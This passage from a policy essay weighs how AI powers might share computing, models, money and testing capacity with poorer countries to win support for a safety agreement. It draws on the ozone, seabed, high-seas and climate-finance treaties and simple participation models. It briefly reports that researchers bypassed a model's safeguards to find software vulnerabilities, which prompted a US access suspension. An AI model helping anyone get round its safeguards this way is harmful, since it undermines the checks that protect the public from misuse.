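Governments again negotiated over sharing ocean resources in talks on marine life beyond national waters. A UN working group took up the subject in 2004 and agreed in 2011 on a package that included nature reserves, environmental assessments, technology transfer and the benefits from marine genetic resources, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 23 March* (2026). These resources include the genes of deep-sea organisms, which companies may use to develop medicines or industrial enzymes. Governments adopted the treaty in June 2023, and it took effect on 17 January 2026. It had 100 parties by 23 September, according to the High Seas Alliance's *The High Seas Treaty reaches 100 parties* (2026).

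Members must report planned collection of these organisms and make samples and genetic sequences available to others. Each year, richer members must also pay a special fund half as much as they contribute to the treaty's ordinary budget, whether or not their companies earn anything. These payments continue until members adopt a formula for sharing the money from commercial use. If consensus fails, a three-quarters majority can adopt the formula, though any member may delay applying it for up to four years.

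This is a working example of the provisional payment that the pandemic treaty lacks, but the sum is so small that richer countries may be content to pay it indefinitely.

The special fund does not exist yet. Preparatory talks ended in April 2026 with a recommendation that a 35-member committee write the fund's founding document, according to UNSW's *Financing the high seas* (2026). Nineteen seats would go to developing countries, 12 to richer ones, and four to Indigenous peoples and local communities. The treaty's second conference would then consider the document, so the fund will probably not begin work for at least another two years. Governments also left parts of the financial rules undecided, including what to do about members that fall behind on payments.

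The first conference of the high seas treaty is due to open on 11 January 2027, and only countries that have ratified the treaty can vote. South Africa signed in 2025 but will probably be unable to vote, according to *SA risks being benched as world decides who controls the high seas* (Walters, 2026). Losing the vote is almost the only penalty for staying out. The United States signed in 2023 but has not ratified, according to the National Law Review (2026), and American companies can still collect organisms from the high seas without contributing to the fund.

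### The $100 billion climate promise

In 2009, richer countries promised to mobilize $100 billion a year by 2020 to help developing countries cut emissions and adapt to climate change. The OECD counted $83.3 billion in 2020 and $89.6 billion in 2021. The total reached $115.9 billion in 2022, two years late. Loans made up more than two thirds of that year's public money, and they count at full value even though recipients have to repay them.

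No treaty set each country's share, so no single government was responsible for the shortfall. Governments also had not agreed in detail on what counted as climate finance. Contributors to the ozone fund, by contrast, owe shares based on the UN's scale for dividing its budget, and a joint committee approves the spending. In 2024 governments set a new climate goal of $300 billion a year by 2035, which many developing countries considered far too low. According to UNFCCC's *Strengthening climate multilateralism for a new era of delivery* (2026), governments at the November 2026 climate conference in Antalya made progress on some financial questions, failed to agree on the main political text, and will return to the problem of access to finance in 2027.

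### The problem of learning from successful treaties

| Case | Restriction | Offer to poorer countries | Who pays | Penalty for staying out | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Ozone-destroying chemicals | Ten-year delay, extra costs of switching | Richer members, in fixed shares | Trade bans | 198 parties, 99.5 percent phase-out |
| Seabed terms, 1982 | Private seabed mining | Technology, reserved sites, revenue | Mining companies | No recognized mining rights | Most richer countries stayed out |
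| Seabed revision, 1994 | The same, with looser terms | Reserved sites, revenue | Mining companies | No recognized mining rights | Most richer countries joined, no revenue by 2025 |
| High seas treaty | Harmful activities, unreported collection of organisms | Samples, data, training, a special fund | Richer members | No vote | In force, fund not yet set up |
| Climate finance | Emissions, under national targets | $100 billion a year | Richer countries, without fixed shares | None | Goal met two years late |

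The Montreal Protocol is the only clear success in the table, and it combined payment, delay and a trade ban. Its success is weak evidence that an AI agreement with all three would also succeed, since people study it because it worked, and negotiations that produced no treaty rarely appear in such comparisons. In 1992, for example, richer countries wanted a binding convention on forests. Malaysia and India led the opposition, insisting on control of their own resources, and governments adopted only a statement of principles. A list of treaties would omit this case, although it may be closer to a dispute over AI than the ozone talks were.

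Even a complete list of treaties would not show what payment achieves, because donors are more willing to pay when a problem is cheap to solve. Cheap substitutes for ozone-depleting chemicals kept the ozone fund affordable and also made it easier for countries to comply. When a problem is expensive to solve, governments may offer less money and also comply less, so payments would look more effective than they are. With so few global treaties, researchers can't easily find two that differ only in whether members paid one another.

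The ozone talks also had a powerful government pressing for deep cuts before the fund existed. That government was the United States, the largest producer of CFCs, so the money was needed only to win over the countries that were holding back. In 2026 the United States hosts most frontier AI developers and rejects international controls on them. The ozone fund's record is therefore much better evidence of how to bring India into an AI agreement than of how to start one.

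## What AI powers could offer, and whether the offer would be believed

The ozone fund paid for factory equipment that was safe to share and that donors could not switch off. An offer of AI benefits may or may not be as safe and dependable, depending on what the AI powers share.

*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the British research group GovAI, describes three things that states and companies could share: the resources used to develop AI, access to finished systems, and part of the money AI earns. Countries that ask for a share may want economic growth, technological self-determination, or both. Self-determination means that a country can develop, adopt and regulate technology according to its own needs, without undue outside control. A cheap foreign chatbot for rural clinics might help with growth but leave the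 country just as dependent on foreign technology.

### Computing power, models and money

Sharing the computing power, trained people, data and knowledge of training methods needed to develop AI would do the most for self-determination. Governments could pool chips, much as European states share the CERN physics laboratory, or the AI powers could pay for developers in poorer countries to rent them. If an H100 chip rents for $2 an hour, 1,000 of them would cost about $18 million a year. Training with 10²⁵ FLOP would take them about ten months, so a gift of this size would support local research without producing a frontier model. A much larger gift would be more dangerous, and AI companies would resist giving up chips they want for themselves.

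Chips are also of little use without engineers. Dennis and colleagues cite a finding that only about a fifth of the AI researchers trained in India were still there in 2022. Training programmes without local jobs would therefore partly benefit employers in the United States.

Access to finished models would help growth sooner and cost the giver less, because the developer has already paid for the training. In January 2025 a ChatGPT Plus subscription cost $20 a month worldwide, which was at least a fifth of average income in low-income countries. OpenAI has since introduced a cheaper plan, starting in India. Developers can lower prices in poor countries only so far, though, because customers elsewhere can disguise their location to get the lower price.

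A hosted model, which runs on the provider's servers, does little for a country's self-determination because the provider decides who may use it and for what. Downloadable weights do much more, but developers lose control of a model once they publish its weights (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

Of the benefits AI powers could offer, money does the least to spread dangerous capabilities, and recipients can spend it on whatever they need most. Under one proposal, the Windfall Clause, AI companies would promise to donate part of any profits above a very high threshold, such as a noticeable fraction of world economic output. Governments could also tax AI profits and increase foreign aid, or set up an international fund that buys shares in AI companies and distributes the dividends. But only five of 31 donor countries exceeded the UN's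 aid target of 0.7 percent of national income in 2023. Voluntary promises by companies may be no more reliable. OpenAI originally capped its investors' returns and assigned anything above the cap to its parent nonprofit, but it dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025.

### Votes and testing bodies

The AI powers could also offer other countries a say in the rules, which Dennis and colleagues call "sharing governance". This would cost little and spread no dangerous capability. But it would not bring poorer countries any data centres, so a government that mainly wanted growth might value it less than India or Pakistan would.

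AI powers could help poorer countries run national testing bodies, which would give those countries some ability to regulate foreign models. A team of 40 people at $75,000 each, plus $2 million for computing, would cost $5 million a year, so teams in 20 countries would cost $100 million a year. Tests in local languages would also help the AI powers' own developers. The testers would learn ways around safeguards, but this is much less dangerous than having a copy of the model.

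A new testing institute in Nairobi or Dhaka would also need access to models before their public release. Anthropic gave this kind of access to the US government, Britain's AI institute and several private groups, which tested Fable 5's safeguards before its release in June 2026, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

| Offer | Main cost to the giver | Growth | Self-determination | Spread of dangerous capability | Can the giver take it back? |
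|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rented computing power | Chips its own companies want | Slow | Some | Moderate, if the provider monitors use | Yes, at once |
| Hosted models | Running costs | Fast where people are online | Little | Low to moderate | Yes, at once |
| Downloadable weights | Lost sales and control | Fast where computers are available | A lot | High for the most capable models | No |
| Money | The sum itself | Depends on how recipients spend it | Some | Low | Future payments only |
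| Votes | Control over the rules | Little | A say in the rules | None | Only by leaving or changing the treaty |
| Testing bodies | Funding and early access to models | Little | Ability to regulate | Low | Funding and access, but not skills |

### Five difficulties

Dennis and colleagues warn that benefit sharing may be redundant, intractable or dangerous, that rivalry between the leading states may limit it, and that it could be used for coercion.

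A treaty that offered cheap access to AI might give countries something they would soon have got from the market anyway. By early 2025, people in more than 150 countries had downloaded open models such as Meta's Llama 2, hundreds of millions of times in total, and falling prices have since made hosted models more affordable. Countries are much less likely to get votes or testing bodies from the market.

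Sharing AI's benefits may be unworkable because several donors have to act together and one benefit often depends on another. For example, a free AI model would not reach most people in sub-Saharan Africa, where only 37 percent were online in 2023. Recipients could also disagree about how to divide the benefits. If donors split $1 billion equally among the G77's members, Barbados and India would each get about $8 million. If they split it by population, Barbados would get about $50,000 and India about $280 million.

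Rivalry between the United States and China gives both countries a reason to seek other governments' support, but also a reason to keep their best technology at home. Dennis and colleagues expect sharing to be most contentious when AI matters most strategically. So the AI powers may share less just as their technology becomes more valuable to other countries.

### How likely the promise must be

A government that accepts an AI safety agreement takes on costs now in return for benefits that may never arrive. The earlier version of the participation condition ignored this risk and treated staying out as worth nothing. A fuller version is

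p × B + S − C ≥ O

where p is the chance that the AI powers keep their promise and O is the value of staying out. As before, B stands for the shared benefits (now including members-only warnings), S for the safety gained by joining and C for the cost of complying.

Suppose B is 10, S is 2, C is 6 and O is 3. The country should join if 10p + 2 − 6 is at least 3, so p must be at least 0.7. The country would end up with 6 if the AI powers kept their promise, twice what it would have outside the agreement, and with −4 if they broke it. A government that saw a 60 percent chance of the promise being kept should therefore refuse, even though the deal as written is good for the country.

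Cheap open-weight models raise O. If a free model does much of what the promised one would do, O might rise from 3 to 5, and p would have to be at least 0.9. If O reached 7, p would have to be 1.1, which is impossible. The AI powers would then have to raise B to at least 11, or higher if anyone doubted their promise. Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that China was about six months behind the United States at the frontier, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026). Many Chinese developers publish their weights, so a country that turned down American access might not wait long for something similar.

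Open models weaken some offers more than others. A country that joined an agreement in return for money could usually keep using open models, so they would be equally useful to it whether or not it joined. Open models make joining less attractive when they can replace what is offered, or when members have to give them up. An agreement that banned the most capable open models and offered hosted access in return would have both problems.

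### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the United States showed how quickly it could cut off foreign users. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order that called for a voluntary framework for frontier models and stated that it did not authorize mandatory licensing. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. It gave Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity.

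On 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend access to both models for every foreign national, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled the models for everyone. Lawfare describes this as the first time the United States had enforced export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Just Security calls the order's breadth unprecedented and notes that the government does not publish letters of this kind.

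The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used it to find software vulnerabilities. Anthropic says in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several less capable models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the danger, but if it is right, foreigners could still find these vulnerabilities with other models after the order cut off their access to the American one.

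The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. Mythos 5 had come back a few days earlier for approved American organizations. The Commerce Department's letter also covered those organizations' foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press, but Anthropic was still working with the government to restore access for its international partners. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls the outcome a "fragile truce".

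Some of America's closest allies also lost access under the order, which was not aimed at poorer countries. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, responded that "it is never a good idea to have one option", Axios reported. The governments of countries like Ghana and Bangladesh have even less influence in Washington than Canada's does, so they have good reason to lower their estimates of p.

One episode does not show that the United States would break a treaty. It had not promised other countries that these models would stay available, the interruption lasted less than three weeks, and Anthropic's older models kept working. An agreement that offered models from the previous year would not have been affected, and those models would have been less dangerous to share. But a hospital that relied on the newest model could have come to harm within hours, and would have had no right to an explanation.

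The government has kept its influence over releases. OpenAI limited its launch of GPT-5.6 on 26 June at the administration's request, and received approval for a broad release in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps together amount to compulsory licensing, although the think tank, which is close to the Democratic Party, accepts that a government may sometimes need to restrict a dangerous model. The administration finalized its framework in August but did not publish it. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner 2026) lists as unresolved whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. Until that is clear, no American developer can firmly promise a foreign testing body early access to its models.

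A safety agreement would have trouble avoiding this problem, because it would need a way to stop the use of a dangerous model. The parties could agree to give notice of any suspension and written reasons for it, except in an emergency, and to provide an older model in the meantime. These rules would make the promise of access more reliable without guaranteeing access to a model that had become unsafe.

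### Relying less on trust

A country can also limit what it loses if the promise fails. Suppose the benefits and costs in the example are spread evenly over ten years, and the country may stop complying if nothing arrives in the first year. If the AI powers keep their promise, it still ends up with 6. If they never deliver, it loses 0.4 in the first year and then gets 2.7 from nine years outside the agreement, a total of 2.3. It should join if

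6p + 2.3(1 − p) ≥ 3

which is true when p is at least about 0.19. Being able to leave early therefore makes the offer acceptable to a government that thinks it will probably be cheated.

This calculation is optimistic, because a supplier could keep its promise until the country depended on its models and then make new demands. Some effects of complying would also be hard to undo, since inspectors would still know what they had learned about a data centre, and a company that had moved its investment elsewhere might not return. The AI powers would take a risk too, because a country that can stop complying after a missed payment could use a minor delay as an excuse to stop.

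Trained staff and money paid in advance are dependable benefits because the giver can't take them back, and they are fairly safe to share because they are of limited use for building a dangerous model. But they don't give a country access to frontier AI, which some governments want most.

### What is on offer now

In February 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global fund to build AI capacity in developing countries, with a target of $3 billion. Split equally, that would give each G77 member a single payment of about $23 million. The whole target is less than a third of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. The fund was still a proposal in September, when Congo's prime minister backed it.

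China offers mostly training and equipment. In 2024 it promised to hold ten AI training programmes for developing countries by the end of 2025, and it has since offered to host such work at its planned World AI Cooperation Organization. Beijing publishes little detail about its foreign aid, so outsiders cannot easily compare what it spends with what it promises. The most reliable Chinese benefit may be the open-weight models that people have already downloaded, since Beijing cannot recall them, though it could stop companies from publishing new ones.

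The main American offer is commercial. Under a July 2025 executive order, the American AI exports program combines chips, models and software into packages for foreign buyers. Companies chosen for it get faster export licences, priority for federal credit and diplomatic support, according to Axios' *Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls* (2026). Buyers may get better financing, but they still have to pay. *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the government should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that companies would have made anyway.

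The June order damaged this offer as well. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the strategy behind the program was "no longer relevant to decision makers" in the government. Joseph Hoefer, a lobbyist, thought the order might be a one-off and that the program was still worth joining. Buyers who want the most advanced data centres also have few alternatives, because no other country is close to the United States in building them or supplying chips.

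Earlier American promises were small. Dennis and colleagues report that in 2024 the United States pledged $100 million through a partnership to expand access to AI in developing countries. The US Export-Import Bank approved only about $8 million for foreign purchases of American AI between January 2020 and September 2023. In 2023 Britain, Canada, the United States and the Gates Foundation, with African partners, announced a separate $100 million programme for Africa. In 2025 the United States cancelled more than four fifths of the programmes of USAID, its foreign aid agency, and then closed the agency. Governments that had relied on that aid will take this into account when they estimate p.

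None of these offers requires the recipient to accept inspections or limits on frontier AI. A country can take Chinese training, American credit and UN grants while staying outside any safety agreement, so current assistance increases the value of staying out. The AI powers could reserve extra benefits for members, but making existing aid conditional would mean threatening to take away something countries already have.

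### The effect of sharing on a race

Sharing technology can encourage the country that receives it to compete at the frontier. Suppose entering a race costs 10, winning is worth 100, and a country that is far behind has a 5 percent chance of winning. Its expected winnings are 5, less than the cost of entering, so it stays out. If the leader shares technology that raises this chance to 20 percent, the expected winnings rise to 20 and the country enters. The leader then has a closer rival and may spend less time on safety.

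*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) analyses a mathematical model of states competing over a risky technology. In the model, when the rivals are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable, the lagging state does not use the technology unless it catches up. Helping it catch up can therefore remove a reason for restraint. Dennis and colleagues draw on this work to warn that some forms of sharing could intensify a race.

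But falling behind can also make competitors reckless. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. Participants also responded to their opponent's last move. People playing a simple game are only a rough guide to how governments behave, but the result suggests that keeping a rival far behind can be dangerous too.

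AI powers could offer to share something other than the dangerous technology. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) shows that a leader and a state behind it can sometimes keep to a pact without outside enforcement. The state behind gives up one kind of technology, and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for being ahead are large, this works only if the gap between the two states is neither too wide nor too narrow. That makes sense, because a close rival would rather compete, and a distant one poses too little threat for the leader to share its discoveries.

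Most countries in the Global South are so far behind in AI that modest help, such as a thousand chips for Ghana, would not make them competitors to OpenAI. Sharing with India or the United Arab Emirates is riskier because they have money, engineers and ambitions of their own, and sharing between the United States and China is the riskiest.

Sharing profits could reduce the pressure to race. The model in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on earlier work in which companies choose how much safety to give up for a better chance of winning. It uses a number called enmity, e, to measure how bad it is for a company to lose to a rival. At e = 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, while at e = 0 it is as good as winning. With two equally matched companies and an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, each company's expected payoff is

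0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × (1 − e) × 0.8

This is 0.4 when e is 1 and 0.6 when e is 0.5. If the loser receives part of the winner's profits, losing is less bad, so e falls and each company has less reason to cut safety to win. The same logic should apply to states, but only if they believe the winner will pay. A government that cared mostly about military power might not be satisfied with money.

### Conditions and coercion

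Wiaterek and Snoeij (2025) object in *The Politics of AI Benefit-Sharing* that sharing can become another form of dependence and concentrate power further in the United States and China. Dennis and colleagues describe two ways this could happen. A leading state could restrict a technology that would otherwise spread through trade, then offer to relax the restriction in return for concessions. Or it could supply models generously, wait until public services relied on them, and then threaten to cut off access.

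The participation condition does not protect a country from this. In the example, a country with an O of 3 joins only if p is at least 0.7. If the AI powers first stop selling it chips, O falls to 0, and the country will join if p is at least 0.4. At that level of trust, joining is worth 4 + 2 − 6 = 0 to it, the same as staying out under the ban. The country joins voluntarily in a narrow sense, but it ends up worse off than before the ban, when staying out was worth 3.

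A fairer test would use the value of O before the AI powers imposed any restrictions. Raising B above what a country already had is an offer, while lowering O is a threat. Proposals that rely on withholding chips from non-members, such as Chips for Peace and the Secure Chips Agreement, would fail this test for countries that can buy chips freely today. Supporters can reply that unrestricted sales might be unsafe and that no country has a right to endanger others. That is a good argument for restricting the chips needed for a forbidden training run, but not for cutting off a hospital's ordinary computers to win a vote at the UN.

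Conditions are not always coercive. If the AI powers pay for a testing body and require it to report serious incidents, that requirement serves the purpose of the payment. A requirement to use only American cloud services, or to support the United States in a tariff dispute, would serve the giver's other interests. An agreement could list the permitted conditions and forbid the rest, though a powerful government could still apply pressure privately.

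Wiaterek and Snoeij suggest that countries with large markets, such as India, could demand better terms and help build arrangements that don't depend on the United States or China. Smaller countries could protect themselves by using models from several suppliers and keeping an open-weight model as a backup. They could also ask for a say in any decision to cut them off. For example, a committee on which recipients held half the votes could have to approve every suspension longer than 30 days. The supplier could then still respond to an emergency, but could not cut a country off for months over a trade dispute. An American president could ignore the committee, as governments sometimes ignore trade tribunals, but would then be openly breaking a treaty, whereas the United States had made no such promise in June 2026.
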